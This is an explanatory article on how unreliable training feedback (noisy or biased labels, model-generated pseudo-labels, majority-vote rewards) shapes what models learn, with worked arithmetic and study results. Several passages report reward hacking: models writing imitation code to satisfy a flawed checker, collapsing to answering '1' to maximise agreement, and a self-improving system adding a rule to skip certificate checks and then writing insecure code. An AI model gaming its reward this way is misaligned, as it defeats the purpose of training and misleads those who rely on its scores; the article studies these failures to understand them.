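# Feedback reliability error: how unverified pseudo-labels, synthetic text and biased rewards distort what a model learns

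## What makes training feedback unreliable

Feedback reliability error is the gap between the outputs a feedback signal marks as good and the outputs that are true or wanted, insofar as that gap changes what a machine-learning model learns. A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers show it examples, or score its attempts at a task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the outputs marked as good more likely. The feedback signal is whatever determines which outputs those are. People used to supply most of this feedback, one judgement at a time. Because people are slow and expensive, models now supply a growing share, and much of that share goes into training without anyone checking it against the truth.

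The phrase is a descriptive label and not a settled technical term. Researchers who work on the problem mostly do so under narrower names.

### Labels, text and rewards

The oldest form of feedback is the label, such as the word "dog" attached to a photograph or "abusive" attached to a message. The model predicts a label, and training moves the prediction towards the attached label. When a language model trains on text, it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and training treats whatever token comes next in the passage as correct. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, which are scores for whole answers. The model in training, called the policy, samples complete answers, called rollouts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a program that compares the answer with a key, or from a reward model, which developers fit to human or AI judgements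 so that it can score outputs nobody has read.

What a model learns depends on its training distribution, which is how often each kind of input and output occurs in the training data and how much weight each is given. Feedback can change that distribution in three ways.

Relabelling leaves the inputs alone and changes the answers attached to them. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) describes a method in which a reward model predicts which reply people would prefer in pairs that no person has compared. The method keeps the confident predictions as pseudo-labels and treats them as if they were human judgements. When a confident prediction is wrong, the pair stays in the data with the wrong answer attached.

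Replacing real data with model samples is more drastic, since the inputs can shift along with the outputs. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes language models writing new prompts from a few seed examples, rewriting existing prompts and writing the answers. If the model seldom writes about a topic, that topic becomes rare in the data, even if every passage is accurate.

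Reweighting keeps all the outputs but changes how much each one counts in training. In the reinforcement learning used to train most reasoning models, the system samples several answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Filtering is a cruder form of reweighting that uses only weights of one and zero. To build FineWeb-Edu, a large web corpus, developers had a language model rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to decide which pages to keep. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the resulting corpus did better on standard knowledge tests, which suggests that feedback from a model can be useful.

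### Two labellers who are both right 900 times in 1,000

Suppose a company wants to train a filter for abusive messages and has 1,000 messages to train it on, 500 abusive and 500 harmless. Of the harmless messages, 100 are written in a regional dialect. Two labellers each label all 1,000 messages, and each gets 900 right.

The first labeller is tired and makes 100 mistakes at random, 50 on abusive messages and 50 on harmless ones, so about 10 of them are on dialect messages. The second is alert but reads the dialect as hostile. He marks all 100 dialect messages as abusive and makes no other mistakes.

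A model trained on the first labeller's work meets 90 dialect messages with the label "harmless" and 10 with the label "abusive". Nothing about the 10 sets them apart from the 90, so there is no rule to learn from them, and the best guess for a new dialect message is "harmless". The same holds for every other kind of message: roughly nine labels in ten point the right way. If the pile grows to 100,000, the share of wrong labels stays at a tenth while the majority in each group becomes harder to miss. The model can end up more accurate than the person who taught it. (It needs enough similar messages for this, and training that stops short of memorising each label individually.)

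The second labeller's mistakes all involve dialect. The labeller marked all 100 messages in the dialect as "abusive", so dialect is the most dependable clue in the data, and the model learns it as a rule. A set of 100,000 messages would contain 10,000 examples that support this rule. The model ends up about 90% accurate overall but wrong on every harmless message in the dialect.

If the company tests each model against fresh labels from its own labeller, the second model scores higher, even though it treats a whole community's speech as abuse. It agrees with its labeller almost perfectly, while the first model, which is nearly always right, agrees with its labeller about 90% of the time.

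The first labeller's error is random and the second's is systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give a usable definition, in terms of a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that accepts or rejects an output before training uses it. Random error is independent of the question and the answer once the truth is fixed. Systematic error is a function of them. For random error the arithmetic is short. Write ρ₊ for the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ₋ for the rate at which it rejects right ones, and let the truth be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

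average reward = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × truth.

The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is the fraction of the difference in reward between right and wrong answers that remains, on average, after labelling errors. As long as J is positive, right answers still earn more on average, so learning moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If "abusive" counts as acceptance, the first labeller has ρ₊ = ρ₋ = 0.1, so J = 0.8. The second has ρ₊ = 100/500 = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0, so his J is also 0.8. J is a more careful summary than plain accuracy, but it still fails to distinguish the two labellers because the formula assumes that errors depend only on the true label, while the second labeller's errors depend on the dialect.

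Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, on sums of long decimals, where the right answer is always known. Moderate random error mostly delayed learning. For systematic error, they had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and they got almost every sum wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that 85.6% of sums were right with a clean checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

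Another of the planted faults is the clearest evidence against judging feedback by its error rate alone. The checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value on either side, and the models levelled off below their potential. When the experimenters limited the fault to one side, the checker initially made strictly fewer mistakes, but the results got worse. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance keeps pushing the model to overestimate or to underestimate, while a symmetric one doesn't favour either direction.

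Systematic error doesn't always do this kind of damage. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Random error can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips, while a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30%. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence tends to support this, but it is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

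Checkers used in practice can also make systematic errors. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Lambert offers a rule of thumb for preference data, which records which of two answers is judged better. He says human judgements have high noise (random error) and low bias (systematic error), while synthetic judgements have low noise and high bias. This rule can understate human bias, because a labeller may consistently mishear a dialect, and a company that hires many labellers from one place may get the same error from all of them.

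Averaging a model's labels over several rounds reduces only the errors that vary from round to round. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a reward model that trains on its own judgments. To make them more stable, it adds its current preference on an example to the average of the pseudo-labels it gave that example in earlier rounds. If the model errs in the same direction every round, the error remains after averaging.

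### What nobody can check and what nobody did check

Feedback is unverifiable when there is no practical, independent way to test whether it is true. A test is independent if its errors come from somewhere other than the model or signal being tested. A test can be impractical for two different reasons, and Egashira and colleagues name both when they say that a true verifier is often "too expensive to use or technically infeasible".

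Lambert reprints a scoring rubric whose items differ widely in how easily they can be verified. The rubric is for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which a short program could count. Another requires each artefact to come from a different culture and period. A historian could check this in an afternoon, but nobody has a historian check each of a million training examples. A third item asks whether the answer "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery", which historical records cannot settle. Asking readers whether they felt intrigued gives evidence about those readers.

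The provenance could have been checked, unlike the intrigue, which cannot be checked even in principle. Much of the unverified feedback in training could also be checked, but paying people to do it is expensive. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the pseudo-label "dog" is right. However, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a million judgements would cost about $1 million or more from people and less than $10,000 from a model.

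Gupta and Joshi say that when the reference answer comes from the policy itself, a rubric or a judge, the errors that an independent source would have exposed become "systematic by construction". Taken literally, this is a little strong, because random errors don't become systematic just because they go unchecked. The claim fits better when the model's own beliefs supply the reference answer. The errors then follow whatever the model tends to get wrong, and checking against the same beliefs won't reveal them.

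Developers usually run local checks instead, testing one example at a time with a confidence threshold, a content filter or a reviewer who reads a single answer. Passing a confidence threshold shows that the model gave its own answer a high probability. Passing a filter shows that a text contains none of the patterns on the filter's list. A reviewer who speaks the dialect can establish that a particular message is harmless, and would catch any of the second labeller's mistakes that she reviewed, but a reviewer who misreads the dialect as he does would approve all 100. Either way, a verdict on one message doesn't show how the errors that the check missed are distributed across the rest.

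### Neighbouring terms

Label noise means wrong labels in a training set, whether random or systematic, and whether or not they change what the model learns.

In work on pseudo-labels, confirmation bias means that a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a run in which performance first rose, then deteriorated rapidly as the pseudo-labels got worse. It also reports that masking the wrong pseudo-labels kept performance stable.

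Reward misspecification is a fault in the criterion, so even a judge who applied it perfectly would reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi distinguish this fault from verifier error because a better judge fixes only verifier error.

Yang and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Egashira and colleagues regard the failures that systematic errors cause in reinforcement learning as a special case of reward hacking.

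Feedback reliability error spans all four. It includes wrong labels, badly chosen criteria and scores that a policy has learned to exploit, if the fault affects what the model learns.

### Where models learn from such feedback in 2026

Training models on their own output is an old idea. *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a forum post about research from 2022, lists projects at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain. Its author traces the underlying technique back to at least 1963 and concedes that recent experiments had found more benefit than harm.

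By 2026 the practice is used in most stages of model development. Yang and colleagues survey systems in which a model gathers or writes its training data, selects what to keep, trains on that selection, revises its answers during use, and helps evaluate itself. They use the term "self-improvement" only for loops that run without ongoing human annotation or correction. Each round builds on the previous round's outputs, so a bias in the selection step becomes part of the data for the next update.

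The flawed feedback that Yang and colleagues describe falls roughly into two kinds, inconsistent and biased. A language model acting as judge may be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or giving the same answer different grades on two occasions. Models also tend to favour their own writing, and training loops in which a model rewards itself strengthen this bias. Yang and colleagues also mention Ratchet, a system that keeps a library of learned skills and retires the ones that don't work. If the judge wrongly passes failures often enough, the statistics used to decide which skills to retire become biased, and collecting more trials does not correct them.

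People are still part of the process. According to Lambert, synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data, the example prompts and replies used to teach a model to follow requests. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and that the ground truth in benchmarks still has to come from people.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cover systems that revise their own prompts, memories, tools and even their procedure for making revisions. These systems get feedback from data, from interaction with an environment or from evaluating themselves. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell. They also describe an experiment with a contaminated benchmark, in which some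 tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which programs ordinarily reject. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. The model's weights didn't change, but later versions inherited the instruction. They wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, and continued to do so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

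## Confident pseudo-labels in image classification

Photographs are easy to collect but take a lot of work to label, because a person has to look at each one. Semi-supervised learning tries to reduce this work by training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In its simplest form, self-training, the model labels the rest. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, traces the idea to papers from 1965 and 1975, and the term "pseudo-label" to 2013.

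Image classification is convenient for studying wrong pseudo-labels because researchers can count them. The "unlabelled" images in these experiments have true labels, which the researchers withhold from the model.

### From forty labels to fifty thousand

Most of the work below uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. Its 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures are split equally among ten classes, such as planes, ships and dogs. Suppose the model sees the true labels of only four training pictures per class. Pseudo-labelling then works as follows.

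1. Train a classifier on the forty labelled pictures.
2. Run it on the other pictures. For each one it outputs ten probabilities that add up to one, and the largest of these is its confidence.
3. Where the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, attach the most probable class as a pseudo-label. Leave the remaining pictures out for now.
4. Train on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together.
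5. Return to step 2 with the new classifier.

The best-known version comes from Google Research. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, make two altered copies of every unlabelled picture. The light alteration is at most a mirror flip and a small shift. The heavy one distorts colours and shapes and blanks out a patch. The model's prediction on the light copy supplies the pseudo-label, and training then pushes its prediction on the heavy copy towards that label. For a picture with pseudo-label ŷ, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

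−ln p(ŷ | heavy copy) if the confidence on the light copy is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise.

The second copy matters because the model learns very little from a picture it already classifies confidently. If the model gives "ship" a probability of 0.96 and then trains on the same picture with the label "ship", the loss is only 0.04. If it gives "ship" a probability of 0.5 on the heavily altered copy, the loss is 0.69, and the model can learn that the smeared and patched object is still a ship.

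With forty labels, the better variant of FixMatch misclassified 11.39% of test images, compared with about 64% for a network trained only on those forty images. With 250 labels, the error rates were 5.07% and roughly 40%. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy image alteration with a second light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

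The averages hide how much results depend on the random seed and the choice of labeled examples. On one fixed set of forty labels, five runs that differed only in their random seed ended with errors between 5.46% and 13.32%. With a single label per class, training on typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78%, while training on outliers gave 10%, so a poor start can evidently persist to the end of training.

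### How an early mistake gains confidence

Suppose the model gives a photograph of a ship a 0.96 probability of being a plane. This exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so training now reduces −ln p(plane) by raising p(plane). The true label doesn't appear in this expression. Training on the photograph also raises p(plane) for similar ones. Another ship that stood at 0.93 may now cross the threshold and become a second wrong label, which reinforces the error in the next round.

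This is how the confirmation bias mentioned in the previous section arises. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, add that the resulting model tends to resist later changes. To study the bias, they used a 13-layer network with no confidence threshold, so nothing filtered out the bad guesses. They gave every unlabelled picture a "soft" pseudo-label, the full list of ten probabilities, and refreshed it after each pass through the data.

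They then tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% ship and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 ship, 0.3 dog". The second put at least 16 pictures with true labels in every batch of 100, where a batch is the set of examples used for one update of the network. The table gives the share of held-out CIFAR-10 pictures that the network misclassified.

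| Set-up in Arazo and colleagues | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

A network trained on the 500 labelled pictures alone got 43.64% of test pictures wrong. Plain pseudo-labelling may therefore have been worse than not using the unlabelled pictures at all, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the labelled-only network had the added benefit of dropout and colour changes.

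Mixup works mostly by stopping the network from training on near-certain targets, which keeps its confidence down. It adds no new information about what is in the pictures. Setting a minimum share of labelled pictures in each batch gives more weight to labels that are true. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch of 100 contains about one labelled picture, and the other 99 targets are the network's own guesses. But when the minimum was raised to 64 labelled pictures per batch, the error went back up to 19.40%, perhaps because the network then saw the same 500 pictures too often and the rest too rarely.

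Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was on the pictures it got wrong. In plain pseudo-labelling that certainty climbed steeply during training, and both remedies lowered it. These measurements are better evidence for the mechanism than the final error rates. The remedies are less dependable than the table suggests. When the researchers switched to a different network, a Wide ResNet, the error with both remedies and 500 labels was 29.50%. The network had fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled pictures. A little dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) cut the error to 14.14%, but more dropout raised it to 30.56%.

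*An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) credits Arazo and colleagues with showing that a minimum of true labels reduces confirmation bias, but notes that FixMatch did better in its own tests with a larger proportion of unlabelled pictures. The difference in the loss functions probably explains most of this apparent conflict. FixMatch averages the labelled and unlabelled losses separately before adding them, so extra unlabelled pictures don't dilute the true labels. Its standard batch has 64 labelled pictures and 448 unlabelled ones, or one in eight, which is not far from 16 in 100.

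*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports tests of FlexMatch, a later method of the same family, with 20, 10, 5 and 2 labels per class. As labels became scarcer, the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels fell non-linearly and confirmation bias rose abruptly. Additional pseudo-labels helped more when supplied early in training, as one would expect if early mistakes lead to later ones.

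### What a confidence threshold selects

A threshold is meant to break this loop at its first step by keeping doubtful labels out. Sohn and colleagues tested this on one set of 250 labels. At a threshold of 0.25, the model used every pseudo-label by the end of training, and 6.39% of them were wrong. At 0.95, it used 98.13% of them, 3.47% of those were wrong, and test error fell from 6.40% to 4.84%.

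The threshold helped, but 3.47% of the labels that passed it were still wrong. If that rate holds across the 50,000 training pictures, about 1,700 labels are wrong even though the model gave each a probability of at least 0.95. At a threshold of 0.99, 2.06% were wrong, whereas the share would have been below 1% if the model's probabilities had been accurate. Test error was slightly higher at this threshold, at 5.05%, though with a single set of labels that difference could easily be chance.

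Feofanov, Devijver and Amini (2021), in *Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Self-learning*, propose a more principled way to choose the threshold for classifiers that combine many voters. Their method balances the number of labels kept against an upper bound on the errors among them. The bound assumes that mistakes fall on examples where the winning class has few votes. Confirmation bias undermines this assumption because it shifts mistakes to examples that the classifier labels confidently.

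Most confidence measures come from a single model, a related weakness that Rodemann, Jansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *In all Likelihoods*. They propose selecting pseudo-labels that look plausible under several models, and their results suggest that this can raise accuracy substantially. This seems a sensible precaution, but it offers less protection than it appears to if all the models learned from the same few labelled examples, because they can then share a mistake.

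### Ships labelled as planes

A count of wrong pseudo-labels doesn't show which classes the errors favour. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and averaged its predictions over all the unlabelled images. Classes were equally common in both the labelled and unlabelled sets, so each class's average should have been near 10%. Instead, the averages were highly unequal, especially early in training, and the imbalance persisted.

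Wang and colleagues suggest that the skew arises because some classes look alike. A model with four examples of each class cannot separate ships from planes very well, and it tends to put the doubtful pictures in one of the two classes. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, so the plane class gained training examples, many of them ships, and the ship class lost them. The model produced this systematic error by itself from balanced data. Wang and colleagues support their explanation by tabulating which classes the model mistook for which, but they hedge it, attributing the skew to similar classes "partially" in one place and "largely" in another.

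Their correction keeps a running average of how much probability each class has been getting, and handicaps the popular classes before the model assigns a pseudo-label:

corrected score = score − λ × ln(average share of the class), with λ = 0.5.

If plane has recently received 20% of the probability and ship 5%, the correction divides the odds of plane against ship by √(20/5) = 2. For our mislabelled ship, at 96% plane and 4% ship, the odds drop from 24 to 1 to 12 to 1. The probability of plane is then about 92%, below the 0.95 threshold, so the picture is left out of training. A second component changes the training loss to require a wider margin for classes that the model seldom predicts.

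With forty labels, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 94.6%, and the first component alone accounted for most of that (93.3%). The gain shrank to 3.1 points with 80 labels and half a point with 250, so the skew reduces accuracy most when labels are scarcest.

The forty-label comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction. FixMatch's better variant had already reached 88.6%, and about 90.5% with distribution alignment, an older technique that scales predictions to match the class proportions in the labelled set. Distribution alignment already treated the symptom of the imbalance, as did a term in Arazo and colleagues' loss that discouraged putting every picture in one class, although Wang and colleagues call the imbalance "previously unknown". An advantage of Wang and colleagues' method is that it does not need the true class proportions.

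CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, can classify pictures without further training. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes, it assigned more than 3,500 pictures to one class, about three times the true number. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only its confident predictions made the imbalance worse. As the confidence threshold rose, the remaining labels were more often correct but less representative of the data, and at 0.95 more than 60 classes received no predictions.

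CLIP alone scored 59.6% on ImageNet, but training on its confident labels with FixMatch lowered the score to 55.7%. Adding the correction raised it to 68.3%. A high confidence threshold still worked best with the correction, which suggests that the threshold helps pick accurate labels as long as something else controls the class totals.

### When self-training can correct itself

Wang and colleagues write that it is "almost impossible" for a model to correct a wrongly pseudo-labelled example unaided. However, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that, under certain conditions, a model fitted to faulty pseudo-labels ends up more accurate than the labels.

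The main condition is "expansion". Call two pictures neighbours if slight alterations could turn both into the same picture. Now take any small group of pictures from one class and add all their neighbours from that class. Expansion means that the enlarged group is always at least some fixed number of times bigger than the original (unless it already fills the class). The proof needs this factor to exceed 3, and it needs fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class to be wrong. It also involves separation, the requirement that slight alterations almost never carry a picture from one true class into another. Write μ for the share of pictures where they do. Then

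new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where c is the expansion factor, or one divided by the worst class's share of wrong labels if that is smaller. If c is 5, 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and μ is zero, the new model is wrong at most 5% of the time. As c falls towards 3, the guaranteed improvement shrinks to nothing.

The reasoning resembles a vote among neighbours. Suppose ten images of ships are wrongly labelled "plane", and their forty neighbours are correctly labelled "ship". The training objective penalises the model for treating neighbours differently and for departing from the pseudo-labels. Classifying all fifty images as ships contradicts ten labels, while classifying them all as planes contradicts forty, so the model does better by correcting the errors.

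Expansion fails when the errors are concentrated in a part of the class that isn't connected to the rest, as in the previous section's abusive-message filter. The second labeller got 100 of the 500 harmless messages wrong, which is under a third. But if a message in the dialect has only other dialect messages as neighbours, adding the neighbours doesn't enlarge the group, and no correctly labelled neighbours can correct the mistakes. The guarantee also fails when a third of one class is mislabelled as a similar class, and it weakens as similar classes raise μ.

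It is hard to check whether real photographs satisfy expansion, because the condition concerns all possible pictures and those in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore examined images from a generative network, where they could search for intermediate pictures, and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. This makes the assumption plausible, at least for some errors.

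The theorem and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. The proof relies on neighbours getting the same label, which the plain method in Arazo and colleagues' experiment doesn't enforce. FixMatch enforces something similar through its heavy alterations, and it collapsed without them. With forty labels, FixMatch also starts far outside the theorem's range, because a classifier that is wrong on 64% of pictures must be wrong on more than a third of at least one class. It usually recovers anyway, helped by the threshold, so the theorem's conditions are evidently sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that recovery, however.

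Takahashi studies a much simpler model under harsher treatment. The classifier is linear, the data come from two overlapping clouds of points, and the model relabels fresh data round after round with no rule about neighbours. When the two classes are about equally common, the result comes close to training on true labels. When one class is much rarer, repeated self-training still beats using the labelled data alone but falls well short of true labels. (Here the classes themselves are unequal, whereas FixMatch created its imbalance out of equal ones.)

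The problem comes from the classifier's offset, the number that shifts the boundary towards one class or the other. Over many rounds, the classifier's weights can become very large relative to the offset, so the boundary loses the shift that unequal classes require. Two changes nearly close the gap. One holds the offset at the value learned from the true labels, and the other starts with soft pseudo-labels and gradually hardens them. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, though Takahashi compares its predictions with simulations.

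The image experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and most of them use small networks trained from scratch, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current classifier would perform. The CLIP test is closer to current practice, because developers now usually start from a large pretrained model. The theory is still unsettled. The current version of Takahashi's paper, which cites work from 2025, still describes the reasons for self-training's success as "not well understood".

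Pseudo-labeling is now also used with language models, where pseudo-labels help train reward models and a majority vote among a model's own answers can serve as a pseudo-label. The failure seen in image classification occurs here too, as the 2026 run in *When Self-Belief Misleads* showed.

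## Majority votes as rewards for reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. It picks each token partly at random, so if it is asked the same maths question 64 times, its working will vary and its answers often will too. The most common answer tends to be right more often than a single answer, so developers have long used voting to get better results from models that are already trained. Since 2025, several groups have also used the most common answer in training, as a pseudo-label for questions that have no answer key.

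### Sixty-four answers to one question

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the answers.

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each and count them. The commonest one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 for training. Give each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
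4. Make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the other questions, then come back to this one with the updated model and hold a new vote.

None of these steps uses the true answer, yet the results were good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the easier problems of MATH-500 it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what it reached when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers to the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. One of the few exceptions was GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, on which the Qwen maths model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%.

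The trained model can also become more accurate than the majority vote it started from. On problems from the AMC, an easier competition, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 20 points higher than the model's original majority vote. This is possible because the model generates new votes after every update and what it learns from one question can carry over to others. The same model gained less on problems where it had less prior knowledge, improving by 45 points on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and by 17 on the hardest.

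### When more votes make the label worse

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Wang and colleagues of the previous section) split the error of a majority vote into two parts. Population-majority bias is present when the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples is wrong. Finite-rollout variation is the chance that the majority answer in an actual sample differs from that answer.

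Their formulas assume that each question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and that the samples are independent. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, m the number of votes (an odd number, to avoid ties) and V the finite-rollout variation. Then

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²),

so V falls exponentially as m grows. The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is

V if p is above ½, and 1 − V if p is below ½.

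More votes therefore push the error towards zero on questions the model usually gets right, and towards one on questions it usually gets wrong. Across a set of questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions with p below ½, which extra samples don't reduce.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. With three votes, the majority is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352.

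| Votes | Majority right if p = 0.4 | Majority right if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 65 | about 5% | about 95% |

Drawing more samples makes the label more accurate on the second question. On the first, it turns a label that was right 40% of the time into one that is almost always wrong. The label also becomes more stable, so another 65 votes would very probably produce the same wrong answer.

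With two possible answers, a wrong label reverses every reward, so the model gets 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Youden's J, the measure from the first section, is then −1, and training pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If the update lowers p from 0.4 to 0.35, the next majority vote of 65 answers is right less than 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 votes in a training run on the AMC problems, and the labels became steadier with more votes, as the formula predicts. They do not try to correct population-majority bias, which they say is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

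### Scattered mistakes

Competition problems have far more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are spread out. Having many possible answers also makes wrong labels less harmful.

A majority vote can pick the wrong label and still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times and the right answer is 204. Ten of its answers are "113", 6 are "204" and the other 48 are scattered over other numbers. The vote makes 113 the label, so the 10 answers that match it are wrongly rewarded and the 6 right answers get nothing. The 48 scattered answers also get nothing, as they should, so three-quarters of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

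The 92% overstates how well the method works, because most of the correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers that differed from one another. In the example, every answer that earned a reward was wrong. J is a better guide to the direction of learning. The checker accepts 10 of the 58 wrong answers and rejects all 6 right ones, so J = 1 − 10/58 − 1, or about −0.17. If 37% of questions had the right label and all the others looked like this one, J would average 0.37 − 0.63 × 0.17, or about +0.26. With only two possible answers per question, all the wrong answers would match, so J would be −1 on each mislabelled question and the same 37% would give an average of 0.37 − 0.63 = −0.26. Whether the labels improve a model or make it worse therefore depends heavily on whether its wrong answers agree with each other.

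(This is a rough guide. It assumes that what the model learns on one question carries over to others, and that every question pulls equally hard.)

They don't all pull equally hard. The usual training rule divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread within the group. As Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out, this favours weak majorities. If a fraction f of the answers earn the reward, the push on each of them is

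√((1 − f)/f).

Each of the 10 winning answers in the example gets a push of 2.3. If 58 of the 64 answers had agreed, each of those would have got about 0.3. The rule therefore pushes each winning answer hardest when the vote is least decisive.

The protection that comes from wrong answers being scattered also fades, because training makes the answers converge. It should be weaker from the start on multiple-choice questions, which have fewer possible wrong answers. Wang and colleagues ran plain majority-vote training on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

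| Model | Before | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |

The two models that started out best improved and the other three got worse, as the decomposition predicts. Five models on one test are too few to locate the threshold between improving and getting worse, and average accuracy is only a proxy for the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

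### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) give the clearest record of a collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers, using three collections of problems, and tested it on competition questions outside the training data.

At first, majority votes worked about as well as true answers. At its peak, the model trained on votes had roughly doubled its original accuracy on all three collections. On MATH (12,000 problems) and old AIME papers (919 problems), it matched a model trained on true answers. On DAPO (17,398 harder problems), it kept up for a while, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then deteriorated, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. By step 1,200, the model trained on votes was responding to every question with incoherent text followed by the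 answer "1".

The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. It measures agreement among the model's answers, which is perfect when the model answers "1" to every question. Shafayat and colleagues note that giving the same response to every question is an optimal strategy under this reward. Solving the problems also produces agreement, and seems to have been the easier way to get it early in training. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

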